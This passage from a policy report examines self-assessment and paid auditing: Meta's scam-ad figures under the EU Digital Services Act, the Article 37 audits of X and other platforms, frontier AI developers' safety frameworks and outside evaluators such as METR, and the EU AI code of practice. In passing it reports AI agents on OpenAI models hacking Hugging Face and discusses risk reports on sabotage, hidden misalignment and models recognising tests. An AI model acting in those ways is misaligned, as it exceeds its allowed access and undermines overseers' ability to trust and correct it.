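Meta "firmly" rejected the December findings and pointed out that they are preliminary. It said that in 2025 it had removed more than 159 million scam advertisements, 92% of them before anyone reported them, and 16 million accounts tied to criminal scam centres. These figures show considerable effort, but they don't measure the remaining risk, because removals rise both when Meta looks harder and when there are more scams. The 159 million removed advertisements also can't be compared with the 15 billion showings a day, because a single advertisement may be shown thousands of times.

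Meta's 2026 assessment cited a concrete case from Maldita, a Spanish fact-checking organisation. In early 2025, nearly 60 fraudulent pages bought more than 570 advertisements, which were viewed almost a million times. Almost half of the advertisements ran for four hours or less to avoid detection. Meta estimated internally that its platforms showed users about a million high-risk scam advertisements every six seconds.

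Outsiders have begun to measure the problem. A study for KommAustria, the Austrian regulator, identified 634,000 fraudulent or problematic advertisements on Facebook and Instagram within three months, which had more than a billion impressions in the EU. About 70% promoted online gambling, so the total is not a count of investment scams. The study shows that a regulator can do something like Gujarat's independent re-measurement instead of relying on the company's own rating.

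The problem extends beyond Meta. BEUC's *Sponsored by Scammers* (2026), a consumer groups' report, describes a test of reporting tools in which Meta ignored 90 of 503 reported advertisements and TikTok ignored 73 of 360.

According to Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană constată cu titlu preliminar că Meta a încălcat Actul privind*, the Commission wants Meta to verify its advertisers' identities, let users easily report large numbers of suspected scams, and base its assessments on the best available evidence about scammers' tactics. An EU official quoted in Hindustan Times' *EU says Meta failing to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads* called the existing measures "easily circumventable". The same article reports that three days earlier, Meta had settled another part of the investigation without a fine by agreeing to make illegal content easier to report.

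Meta's revenue exceeded $200 billion in 2025, according to WPXI's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, so the maximum fine would be more than $12 billion. Meta estimated that it earned $7 billion a year from high-risk scam advertisements worldwide, so that fine would equal about 20 months of this income. Only part of the income comes from the EU, so a fine near the maximum would be a serious deterrent there. But the Commission opened the investigation in April 2024, and Meta has delivered three more yearly assessments since then without paying a fine over scam advertising.

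## The paid audits of large platforms

The DSA supplements the platforms' own assessments and the Commission's investigations with independent audits. Article 37 requires every very large platform to undergo one each year "at its own expense" (Google, 2025). The auditor judges whether the company has met its duties under the act, including the duties in Articles 34 and 35 to assess and reduce systemic risks.

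### What Article 37 requires

The platform picks the auditor, and the act tries to limit the conflict of interest this creates. An audit firm may not sell the platform other services related to the audited subjects in the 12 months before or after the audit. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result. These rules prevent a platform from openly paying for a good result or rewarding the auditor with consulting work. But the platform may still replace an auditor whose report it dislikes, so the rules do not change *q* in the payoff model, the chance that a strict report loses the client. The ten-year limit is also loose. Gujarat's old rules limited pollution auditors to three years with the same plant, and their reports were still unreliable.

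The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data, and the auditor must have proven expertise in risk management. The platform must also verify the auditor's capabilities and independence, following steps the Commission set out in a regulation on audits (EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*).

That regulation, number 2024/436, also governs the opinions. For each duty the auditor concludes "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". An auditor that cannot reach a conclusion must explain why. If a conclusion is not fully positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the platform then publishes a report on how it will carry them out or why it won't.

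A negative conclusion on any one duty makes the overall opinion negative. With about 75 duties to audit, a platform that had a 3% chance of failing each one independently would receive a negative overall opinion about nine times in ten. More than 80% of overall opinions were negative in each of the first two rounds, so they are of little use for judging how well a platform did, and the conclusions on individual duties are more informative.

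### FTI's audit of X

In December 2023 the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, partly over its systemic-risk duties. Three months later X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, started work with a team of ten that included former regulators and a machine-learning specialist. X published the result as *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)*.

FTI gave X negative conclusions on two systemic-risk duties. Under Article 34(2), it found that X had not examined rigorously enough how its algorithms, moderation, advertising and use of data affected each risk. Under its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, X leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. X counted this policy only as a safeguard, but FTI wanted X to assess it as a possible source of risk too. Under Article 35(1), the duty to reduce risks, FTI found that X judged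 its safeguards only by how much forbidden content users reported after its systems had missed it. FTI could not confirm that X had adapted its algorithms to any risk it had identified.

Some of FTI's findings were less harsh. It passed X's risk assessment under Article 34(1), with comments, although X had finished the assessment late. It reached no conclusion on whether X kept its supporting documents, because it could not verify that all of them had ever existed.

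John Albert of the DSA Observatory, a research group at the University of Amsterdam, reviewed all 19 first-round reports. He writes in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that X was the only company to receive a negative conclusion on Articles 34 and 35.

### X's reply and its second auditor

X fixed several small faults that FTI had found, such as contact pages that were hard to reach. But for both systemic-risk duties, X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) states that the company "does not intend to implement the auditor's recommendations". X argued that the Commission was still investigating the same duties, that their meaning was uncertain, and that the Commission's decision might conflict with FTI's findings.

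FTI had also given X a negative conclusion on protecting minors, because X generally accepted whatever age a user entered. X replied that minors were a very small share of its users and that the act did not oblige it to collect more personal data to check ages. It preferred to wait for the Commission's guidelines. The Commission published them in July 2025 and, like FTI, treated a user's own declaration of age as insufficient.

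X replaced FTI with the accounting firm BDO for the second round. In *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report*, BDO withheld its opinion on ten provisions that the Commission was investigating, including Articles 34(1), 34(2) and 35(1). It called its overall opinion "Negative (Qualified)" for that reason alone, and wrote that it would otherwise have been "positive with comments". BDO therefore reached no negative conclusion on any individual duty, including the protection of minors. X may have improved its controls between the two audits, but when it responded to FTI it had planned no new measures to protect minors.

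BDO's report also makes X responsible for interpreting the act's requirements and developing the benchmarks used to apply them. BDO accepted no responsibility to anyone but X for its work, unless it agreed otherwise in writing.

Albert asks whether the switch amounts to "audit capture". X had reason to expect that BDO would withhold these opinions, because BDO belongs to an industry group that had advised its members to do so. But the act doesn't require a platform to keep its auditor, and other EU audit rules force companies to change auditors periodically. The sequence shows how easily a company can replace a critical auditor, but it doesn't prove why X did so.

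### Why auditors withhold opinions

The industry group is the European Contact Group, whose members also include EY, Deloitte and KPMG. According to Albert, its position paper advises auditors in many cases not to give a conclusion on a duty the Commission is already investigating. In the first round of audits, auditors withheld opinions on Articles 34 and 35 for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

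The auditors' stated reason is that the Commission may hold evidence they have not seen. BDO added that it had not received the reasons or criteria behind the Commission's proceedings against X, so it could not identify every risk or design suitable tests. Albert suspects that the auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

FTI's audit gives that fear some basis. FTI was the strictest auditor in the first round, but it was too lenient on two points that the Commission was investigating. It gave X positive conclusions, some with comments, on the platform's public archive of advertisements and on researchers' access to public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included both.

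In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, the German jurist Holznagel (2025) doubts that auditors may lawfully withhold these opinions. Article 37 requires them to assess compliance and has no exception for duties under investigation. A platform can redact sensitive material from the published report, but the auditor must still do the assessment. Auditors also could not blame the platforms for a lack of evidence. EY skipped 14 of Facebook's duties but stated that Meta had cooperated fully with its requests.

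The audit regulation allows auditors to reach no conclusion in some cases, so the dispute is about whether an open investigation is a good enough reason for not reaching one. Auditors have a right to the platform's data whether or not the Commission is also investigating. They don't have the Commission's view of the law, but Holznagel argues that forming a view of the law is part of an auditor's job. He also points out that the regulation treats outside warnings as grounds for doubt, and that doubt is supposed to trigger more testing.

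By December 2025 the Commission had not formally addressed auditors' practice of leaving out subjects under investigation, and it continued in the 2026 round. Scott and Jahangir report that KPMG gave no assessment of TikTok's measures to protect minors, its transparency duties or its tools for reporting illegal content, because regulators in Brussels or Dublin were investigating them. Deloitte left out seven subjects at the online retailer Shein. If auditors also wait for appeals to finish, the duties that worry regulators most could go unaudited for years.

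### Three firms and better results

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat. This concentration could make auditors stricter or more lenient. A platform that wants a large, experienced firm has few alternatives, so it is harder for it to threaten to leave. But the same few firms can agree on cautious practices through their industry group, and a firm that audits five large platforms has more to lose if a harsh report on one alarms the others.

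Only two of the 19 platforms, X and AliExpress, changed auditors for the second round. KPMG audited AliExpress in the first round, but by 2026 AliExpress was using FTI, which X had dropped. FTI then criticised AliExpress's safeguards, so a platform that changes auditors does not always get a more lenient one.

Conclusions on individual duties improved between the rounds, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

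| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services in the analysis | 19 | 23 |
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

*Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, a Compact article by KPMG authors, describes the change as "measurable improvements in compliance". KPMG is one of the auditors, so it has an interest in that reading, but some details support it. Negative conclusions on the rules for recommendation systems fell from between 13% and 25% to none, while those on the duty to tell people promptly what happened to content they had reported rose from 15% to 43%. If auditors had simply become more lenient, negative conclusions would probably have fallen on both.

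Some of the improvement probably comes from learning. In the first round, auditors often criticised platforms for lacking a formal process for assessing risks, and by the second round most platforms had one. A company can fix that problem by writing a procedure, whether or not its service becomes safer.

KPMG's shares add up to 100% without the withheld opinions, so a duty drops out of the count when an auditor declines to judge it. X's negative conclusions on Articles 34(2) and 35(1) disappeared this way, which now looks like progress. But X can explain only a small part of the overall change. If each first-round audit covered about 75 duties, there were roughly 150 negative conclusions in all, and only a few were X's. The second round also included four newly audited services, one of which received the only fully positive report.

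This was Stripchat, a pornographic live-streaming site. In March 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Stripchat and three other pornography sites had failed to protect minors and had not adequately identified and assessed the risks (SCL, *European Commission preliminarily finds Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos in breach*, 2026). That month it also accused Snapchat, which had no negative audit conclusions in 2025, of endangering children by not enforcing age limits (Shelton, *Online porn sites putting kids' safety at risk, EU says*, 2026). Comparing these findings with the audits is slightly unfair to the auditors, because the Commission judged the pornography sites by its July 2025 guidelines, which did not exist for most of the period the audits covered. Even so, a fully positive audit evidently does not show that a service protects children.

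Pornhub's auditor, FTI, did better. It found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors in 2025, before the Commission published its preliminary findings, and again in 2026. It rejected Pornhub's reasons for not checking every visitor's age. FTI gave this opinion while the Commission was investigating Pornhub on the same subject, although other auditors had treated such investigations as a reason to give no opinion.

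FTI kept the engagement after its first negative conclusion, so an auditor does not always lose a client by issuing a strict report. Pornhub may have had little to gain from a more lenient auditor once the Commission had made its own accusation. The audits have not changed Pornhub's policy on age checks.

### Procedure and substance

In most first-round audits of systemic risk, the auditor checked that the platform had a documented process and had matched each risk with a safeguard. For YouTube, EY inspected the scores and thresholds in the risk assessment, but Holznagel found no sign in its report that it had questioned them or estimated the risks itself. In the terms used earlier, these were mostly compliance audits, although the duties call for an adequacy assessment.

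The lack of an agreed standard is the main reason. Hilary Ross of the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies and rights groups, points out in a discussion in *Evaluating the First Systemic Risk and Audit Reports* (Jahangir, 2025) that industries that must assess their risks usually have set methods and benchmarks. Articles 34 and 35 provide neither. The audit firm Forvis Mazars told the Commission that the Commission or an independent body, rather than auditors, should define the criteria.

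In practice, the platforms have supplied many of the criteria themselves. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. For Facebook, EY copied the wording of the act and added Meta's definitions where Meta had them. The act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook defines this as at least seven violations in a year, which lead to a 24-hour block in the country concerned. Holznagel calls this surprisingly friendly to offenders, but EY did not explain whether it was adequate.

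Even where the law is fairly clear, auditors have applied it unevenly. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how eight platforms let users declare that a post is advertising. All eight passed, although their auditors interpreted this duty differently and tested compliance with varying rigour.

The audit regulation also makes it easy for auditors to check little beyond procedure. It requires them to analyse whether a platform assessed its risks diligently and whether its safeguards are effective, but most of its detailed instructions concern the platform's procedures. It requires tests of algorithms only where the auditor has "reasonable doubts". EY stated that it gave no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithms, and KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements for TikTok and LinkedIn. EY did find that YouTube's code matched the platform's public description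 of the main factors behind recommendations, but that comparison can't show whether the recommendations harm anyone.

Professional habit probably contributes. Accounting firms are used to checking records and internal controls, and liability gives them a reason to avoid broader judgements. FTI went further. It tested how readable X's terms were and tried X's reporting tool, which worked outside the EU although X had said it did not. But FTI's negative conclusions on systemic risk also rested mostly on missing assessments, measurements and documents, and it did not estimate how much harm X's algorithms caused.

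### Paying for audits another way

The Commission could remove the platform's hold over its auditor by collecting the audit fees and assigning the auditors itself. The DSA already lets the Commission charge very large platforms a yearly fee to cover the cost of supervision, so it would not need a wholly new way to raise the money. The system would resemble the central payment of auditors in Gujarat, or the US Senate's rejected plan to assign rating agencies to bonds. Each assignment would have to last several years because auditors need time to learn how a platform works.

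Platforms could reasonably object that an auditor chosen by the Commission would work for the authority that investigates and fines them. Having the national regulators assign auditors through the European Board for Digital Services would partly answer this objection. A smaller reform would let the platform choose its auditor but fix the engagement at, say, three years and require a regulator's consent to end it early. X could then still have chosen FTI, but would have needed consent to drop it after one critical report.

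Paying auditors independently of the platforms would work best for duties that a second team can check. Evaluators of an earlier German law on social networks sent platforms many complaints and recorded how they responded. Auditors could test compliance with the DSA's rules on reported content in the same way, and a regulator could repeat a sample of the tests. Even an independently paid auditor would need a standard for how much systemic risk is too much.

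Who pays the auditor also matters less if the platform can ignore the result. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for correcting the breaches behind its fine, on stricter terms than Article 37 sets. An outside auditor will examine the changes, and X must fully implement any recommendations, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). After the Board for Digital Services judged the audit measures insufficient, the Commission clarified several points that X must consider. X has until mid-January 2027 to make the changes and must then submit the audit.

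## AI developers' safety frameworks and the evaluators they choose

From 2023, frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, began to publish safety frameworks containing their own rules for catastrophic risks. They started without a statute to apply, whereas auditors of large platforms have one, however vague. Under a typical framework, the developer decides how capable a model must be to count as dangerous, tests its own models, decides whether to release them and publishes a report. It may also invite outside evaluators, whom it chooses. Later European and American laws build on these frameworks, so their contents now matter to regulators too.

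### One framework, from threshold to release

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, sets thresholds for four dangers: help with making known chemical or biological weapons, help with making new ones, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and automation of research, starting with AI research.

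The research threshold is the hardest to assess. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). Otherwise, the company looks at whether the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to increase further. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, the annual gain is ninefold, and double the pace would bring two such gains in a year, or 81-fold. To detect a doubling, Anthropic must estimate how fast AI would advance without AI's help, which nobody can observe directly.

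Early versions of Anthropic's framework named the tests in advance. Since October 2024 it has called for an argument based on all the evidence, because Anthropic found that its best tests changed too often to fix beforehand. The company's own specialists set out the argument in a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe hidden misalignment (goals that conflict with the developer's) throughout a model is very unlikely. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment.

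After colleagues criticise the draft, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with training or release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors, learn of the decision afterwards. Both must approve it in advance only if it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway.

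Anthropic must commission an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version omits information important for judging the risk. The company judges whether a model has crossed the threshold, though the trust may request a review at any time. A separate yearly compliance audit by outsiders checks only whether Anthropic followed its own procedures and, unlike a review of the risk report, does not assess adequacy.

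In February 2026 Anthropic had to apply an earlier version of the research threshold to Claude Opus 4.6. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the model's sabotage risk.

### When a company changes its own rules

In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed work.

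Anthropic made a much larger change to its framework on 24 February 2026. The earlier version had committed the company to keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. Anthropic (2026) replaced this commitment with two lists. The first list contains measures the company plans to take regardless of its competitors, and the second contains stricter measures that it recommends to the whole industry but does not promise to follow alone.

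Anthropic's main reason was that if a careful developer paused while others went on, the least careful would set the pace. It added that test results had been too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial took so long that stronger models were available before it ended. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the safeguards were more than any single company could put in place. Anthropic could have nominally kept its promise by defining the future safeguards loosely, but said it chose not to because this would undermine the policy's intent.

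The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credited Anthropic with announcing the change openly but argued that it had broken promises other people relied on, which would make later coordination harder. The argument about careless rivals is serious, but every developer can use it, and if they all do, none of them is committed to stopping.

The policy still requires Anthropic to delay in some circumstances, for instance if it is clearly ahead of its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The company may also pause voluntarily. In November 2026 it postponed the first stage of training its next models by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment standards, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, called the decision precautionary. The company can end a voluntary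 pause whenever it is satisfied with its own progress.

Anthropic has changed its research threshold too. In 2025 the lower of two levels was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, while the present threshold refers to the company's entire research staff. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that even a dramatic boost from AI would not meet the threshold if overall progress stayed constant or slowed, because the threshold is meant to identify runaway self-improvement. The reason is coherent, but a higher threshold also means that outside review becomes compulsory later.

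Developers also grade their progress towards their own goals. In February Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that could find ways around its safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete in October, about three months early, based on the company's own comparison.

### Twelve frameworks scored

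In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave quotations and reasons for every score so that others could check their judgements.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 51%.

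| Area | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |

The widest gap is in governance, where companies could copy existing practice from one another or from other industries. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic documented anything like a dedicated executive risk officer. Risk analysis is harder to improve by copying, because even the best practices combined scored only 28%.

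Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The frameworks used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most had almost nothing on how to find dangers the company had not already listed, and on loss of control over AI systems they mainly described research directions. Phrases such as "may consider" left decisions about pausing to the company's discretion. A meat packer also sets its own limits under food safety rules, but it must choose limits it can monitor.

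The scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do, and depend more on whether a commitment is present than on how good it is. The benchmark comes from an earlier proposal co-written by SaferAI staff. Anthropic's 34% is for a version of its framework that it has since replaced. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also warned that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken collectively. Two months later, the highest-scoring company gave its competitors' conduct a larger place in its framework.

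### A nonprofit, a company and a government institute

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be, is the evaluator with the deepest access so far. It relies on donations from individuals, philanthropies and public bodies and takes no funding from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. However, *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement in which METR wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and others had given it non-public access and free computing credits for its research. METR described its early tests for them as informal pilots.

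Faculty is a commercial evaluator owned by the consultancy Accenture. Its chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports, "so independence and transparency are critical". But Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. The EU limits what else auditors may sell to the platforms they audit, but no equivalent limits apply to AI developers' evaluators.

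The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government and publicly funded, so no developer can cut its budget. It describes itself as a research body, not a regulator. Companies give it their models voluntarily, so a developer that disliked its findings could stop cooperating. The institute is also one of METR's donors.

Staff move easily between these organisations and the companies they test. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, came from OpenAI, and the British institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such people know where to look for problems, but they may also share the outlook of their former colleagues, as Kwak's account of cultural capture would predict. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer also has a reason not to offend it.

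Anthropic's framework has independence rules for the formal reviewers of its risk reports. The reviewing organisation, the individuals who do the work and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individuals and their superiors also may not have family, romantic or household ties to anyone at the company. These rules are stricter on personal ties than the EU's main rules for platform auditors, but Anthropic still proposes the candidates, and the trust approves the choice.

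### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

A developer's money can also damage trust in a test that the developer did not officially run. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. The following month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this, and OpenAI had access to many of the problems and their solutions.

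In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, admitted that the group should have been more open. He said its contract had prevented disclosure until around the launch of o3, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch also arranged to withhold the solutions to a set of problems from OpenAI. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 that April, it solved about 10%. The difference from OpenAI's own result does not prove misuse, because OpenAI had tested a different version, probably with more computing power, on an earlier set of problems. But without the disclosure, readers would not have known to ask whether OpenAI had misused its access.

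### Who may stop publication

In September 2026 Anthropic's Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed editorial independence days later. According to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, both companies were still seeking strict control on 5 October over what evaluators could publish. Reuters relied on two unnamed people familiar with the talks and on a contract that barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only to have confidential information removed, not to approve whole reports.

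On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access that the company is developing:

| Access | Publication |
|---|---|
| A narrow investigation (SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit) | Anthropic must approve |
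| More information | No approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can publicly challenge |
| Similar to an employee's (METR) | Much the same rights as in the row above |

AI developers have legitimate secrets, and an evaluator that works with several of them could carry one's methods to another. In an August 2026 update, METR reported two security incidents, including the theft of a key to publicly available models. At Anthropic, evaluators normally have no access to model architecture, customer data or legally privileged material. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR's team there also keeps its work from METR colleagues on other projects.

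Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, where examiners work inside large banks, but acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners represent the state and have legal powers, while METR's staff are at Anthropic by agreement. A voluntary accord that the White House and leading AI companies signed in September supports independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work.

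Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. METR holds no such equity and takes no fee, so the monetary part of *F* in the earlier payoff model is zero. But it still needs access, which a developer can withhold. After AI agents running on OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research visited OpenAI to investigate. The work was planned for two days but took six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps.

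OpenAI redacted non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented, though they said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They praised the access they eventually received, but acknowledged that their drafting and redactions reflected a concern that developers might otherwise stop inviting evaluators after serious incidents. A paid auditor who fears losing a client faces similar pressure.

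Similar terms applied to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several companies. Any company could withdraw partway through, and each could remove non-public information about itself. METR explicitly noted only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval.

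### What a review can establish

METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports before METR staff began working inside the company. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared unredacted drafts arguing that the risk of sabotage by two Claude models was very low but not negligible. The reviewers had to assume good faith in many of the company's answers, and warned that their methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

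In March 2026, METR (2026) published its review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, a month after Anthropic released the public version. A review this late can lead to corrections in the report but cannot delay the model's release. In May, METR published a review of part of another February report, along with an updated version of the review and an appendix on the differences, so readers could see how its opinion changed as Anthropic revised the text. METR has also tested some models before release, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

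*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor must take on trust.

- AAL-1 represents the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mostly assesses particular systems. The proposal recommends it as a baseline for all frontier developers.
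- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and an assessment of the company as a whole. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 take still less for granted. At AAL-4 the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither is yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

METR's embedded team seems closer to AAL-2 than its earlier reviews were, although it cannot normally see the model architecture. Brundage and colleagues also want standard contracts that stop developers shopping for lenient auditors, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for staff who move between developers and auditors, and a body that audits the auditors. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies. Several of the proposal's contributors work for organisations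 that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, so some would gain from wider auditing, though they would also face the stricter rules.

### Skill inside the companies

The strongest practical argument for self-assessment is that the people best able to test a frontier model mostly work for its developer. They know how it was trained, have the computing power to probe it, and may notice when it behaves differently because it recognises a test. Anthropic's framework says that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for outside review. Brundage and colleagues do not want to rely entirely on governments for this expertise, and they warn against expanding the supply of auditors so fast that quality suffers. A rule can also require more assessors than exist, as Europe's shortage of medical device certifiers shows.

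Outside evaluators can do skilled work at a developer's site, however. METR's staff could find gaps in OpenAI's transcripts once they were there, so much of what outsiders lack is access. Rival developers already have the skills. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* (2026) reported a plan for the two companies to test each other's models. A competitor has no fee to lose by being harsh, but it has a commercial interest in finding faults, and two companies that test each other may also both come to prefer leniency.

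### Resignations and warnings from staff

Outside evaluators are not allowed to publish some of the evidence that employees can see. Anthropic shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 of its staff, lets them report breaches of its safety framework anonymously, and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to block safety concerns. Until July 2026, its policy was to share the full reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It narrowed the group because some information had become too sensitive.

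Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, the Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considered current models low-risk. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left the company by early October and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI said it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

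Robinson's criticism is most relevant to self-assessment because it came from the person in charge of the documents that outsiders rely on. People who resign in protest are not a representative sample of staff, but those who stay often own shares in the company. Axios reported in November that the doubts had spread well beyond those who left, and that many employees at both companies no longer thought their strongest internal models could be released safely. OpenAI said new safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

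In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Amodei also calls for legislation on risk assessment, auditing and embedded evaluators, which would leave fewer of these decisions to the companies.

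## The European code of practice for the most capable AI models

Europe already has part of the legislation that Amodei asks for. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry systemic risk, which the law defines as the risk of large-scale harm arising specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under Article 55, developers must assess and reduce these risks, test their models with state-of-the-art methods, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, as ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of big tech* (2025) summarises. Article 55 doesn't set an acceptable level of risk or require developers to use outside testers.

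The details are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) concerns only the companies that Article 55 covers. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and prove it in some other way. Following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

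### From identifying a risk to reporting it

A signatory first writes a safety framework, much like those that developers already had, and gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI developers. Before it releases a model, it goes through four steps:

1. It identifies the risks. Every signatory must examine four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; humans losing control of the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of many people or of powerful decision-makers. It must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to fundamental rights, and decide which ones its model poses.
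2. It analyses each risk by testing the model, working out how the harm could come about, and estimating its probability and severity. The estimate may be a number or a word such as "moderate".
3. It decides whether the risk is acceptable by its own criteria. For the four compulsory risks, these must include measurable levels of capability, at least one of which the model has not reached. The company must add a safety margin, for instance in case its tests failed to draw out everything the model can do. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it may not go ahead until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment.
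4. It reports to the AI Office by the day of release. The report justifies the decision, states the conditions under which that justification would fail, and includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

The company therefore chooses the standard and also takes the measurements. The Basel formula at least sets how severe a year of losses a bank's capital must cover, but AI developers choose the equivalent figure themselves.

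The code doesn't require the AI Office to approve the report before release, just as American regulators don't approve a meat packer's food safety plan in advance. The office can ask for more random samples, which would help it check how the company scored its own tests. At least once a year, the company must also assess for itself whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed it.

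### When outsiders must test the model

Besides running its own tests, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model. It may skip them in two situations:

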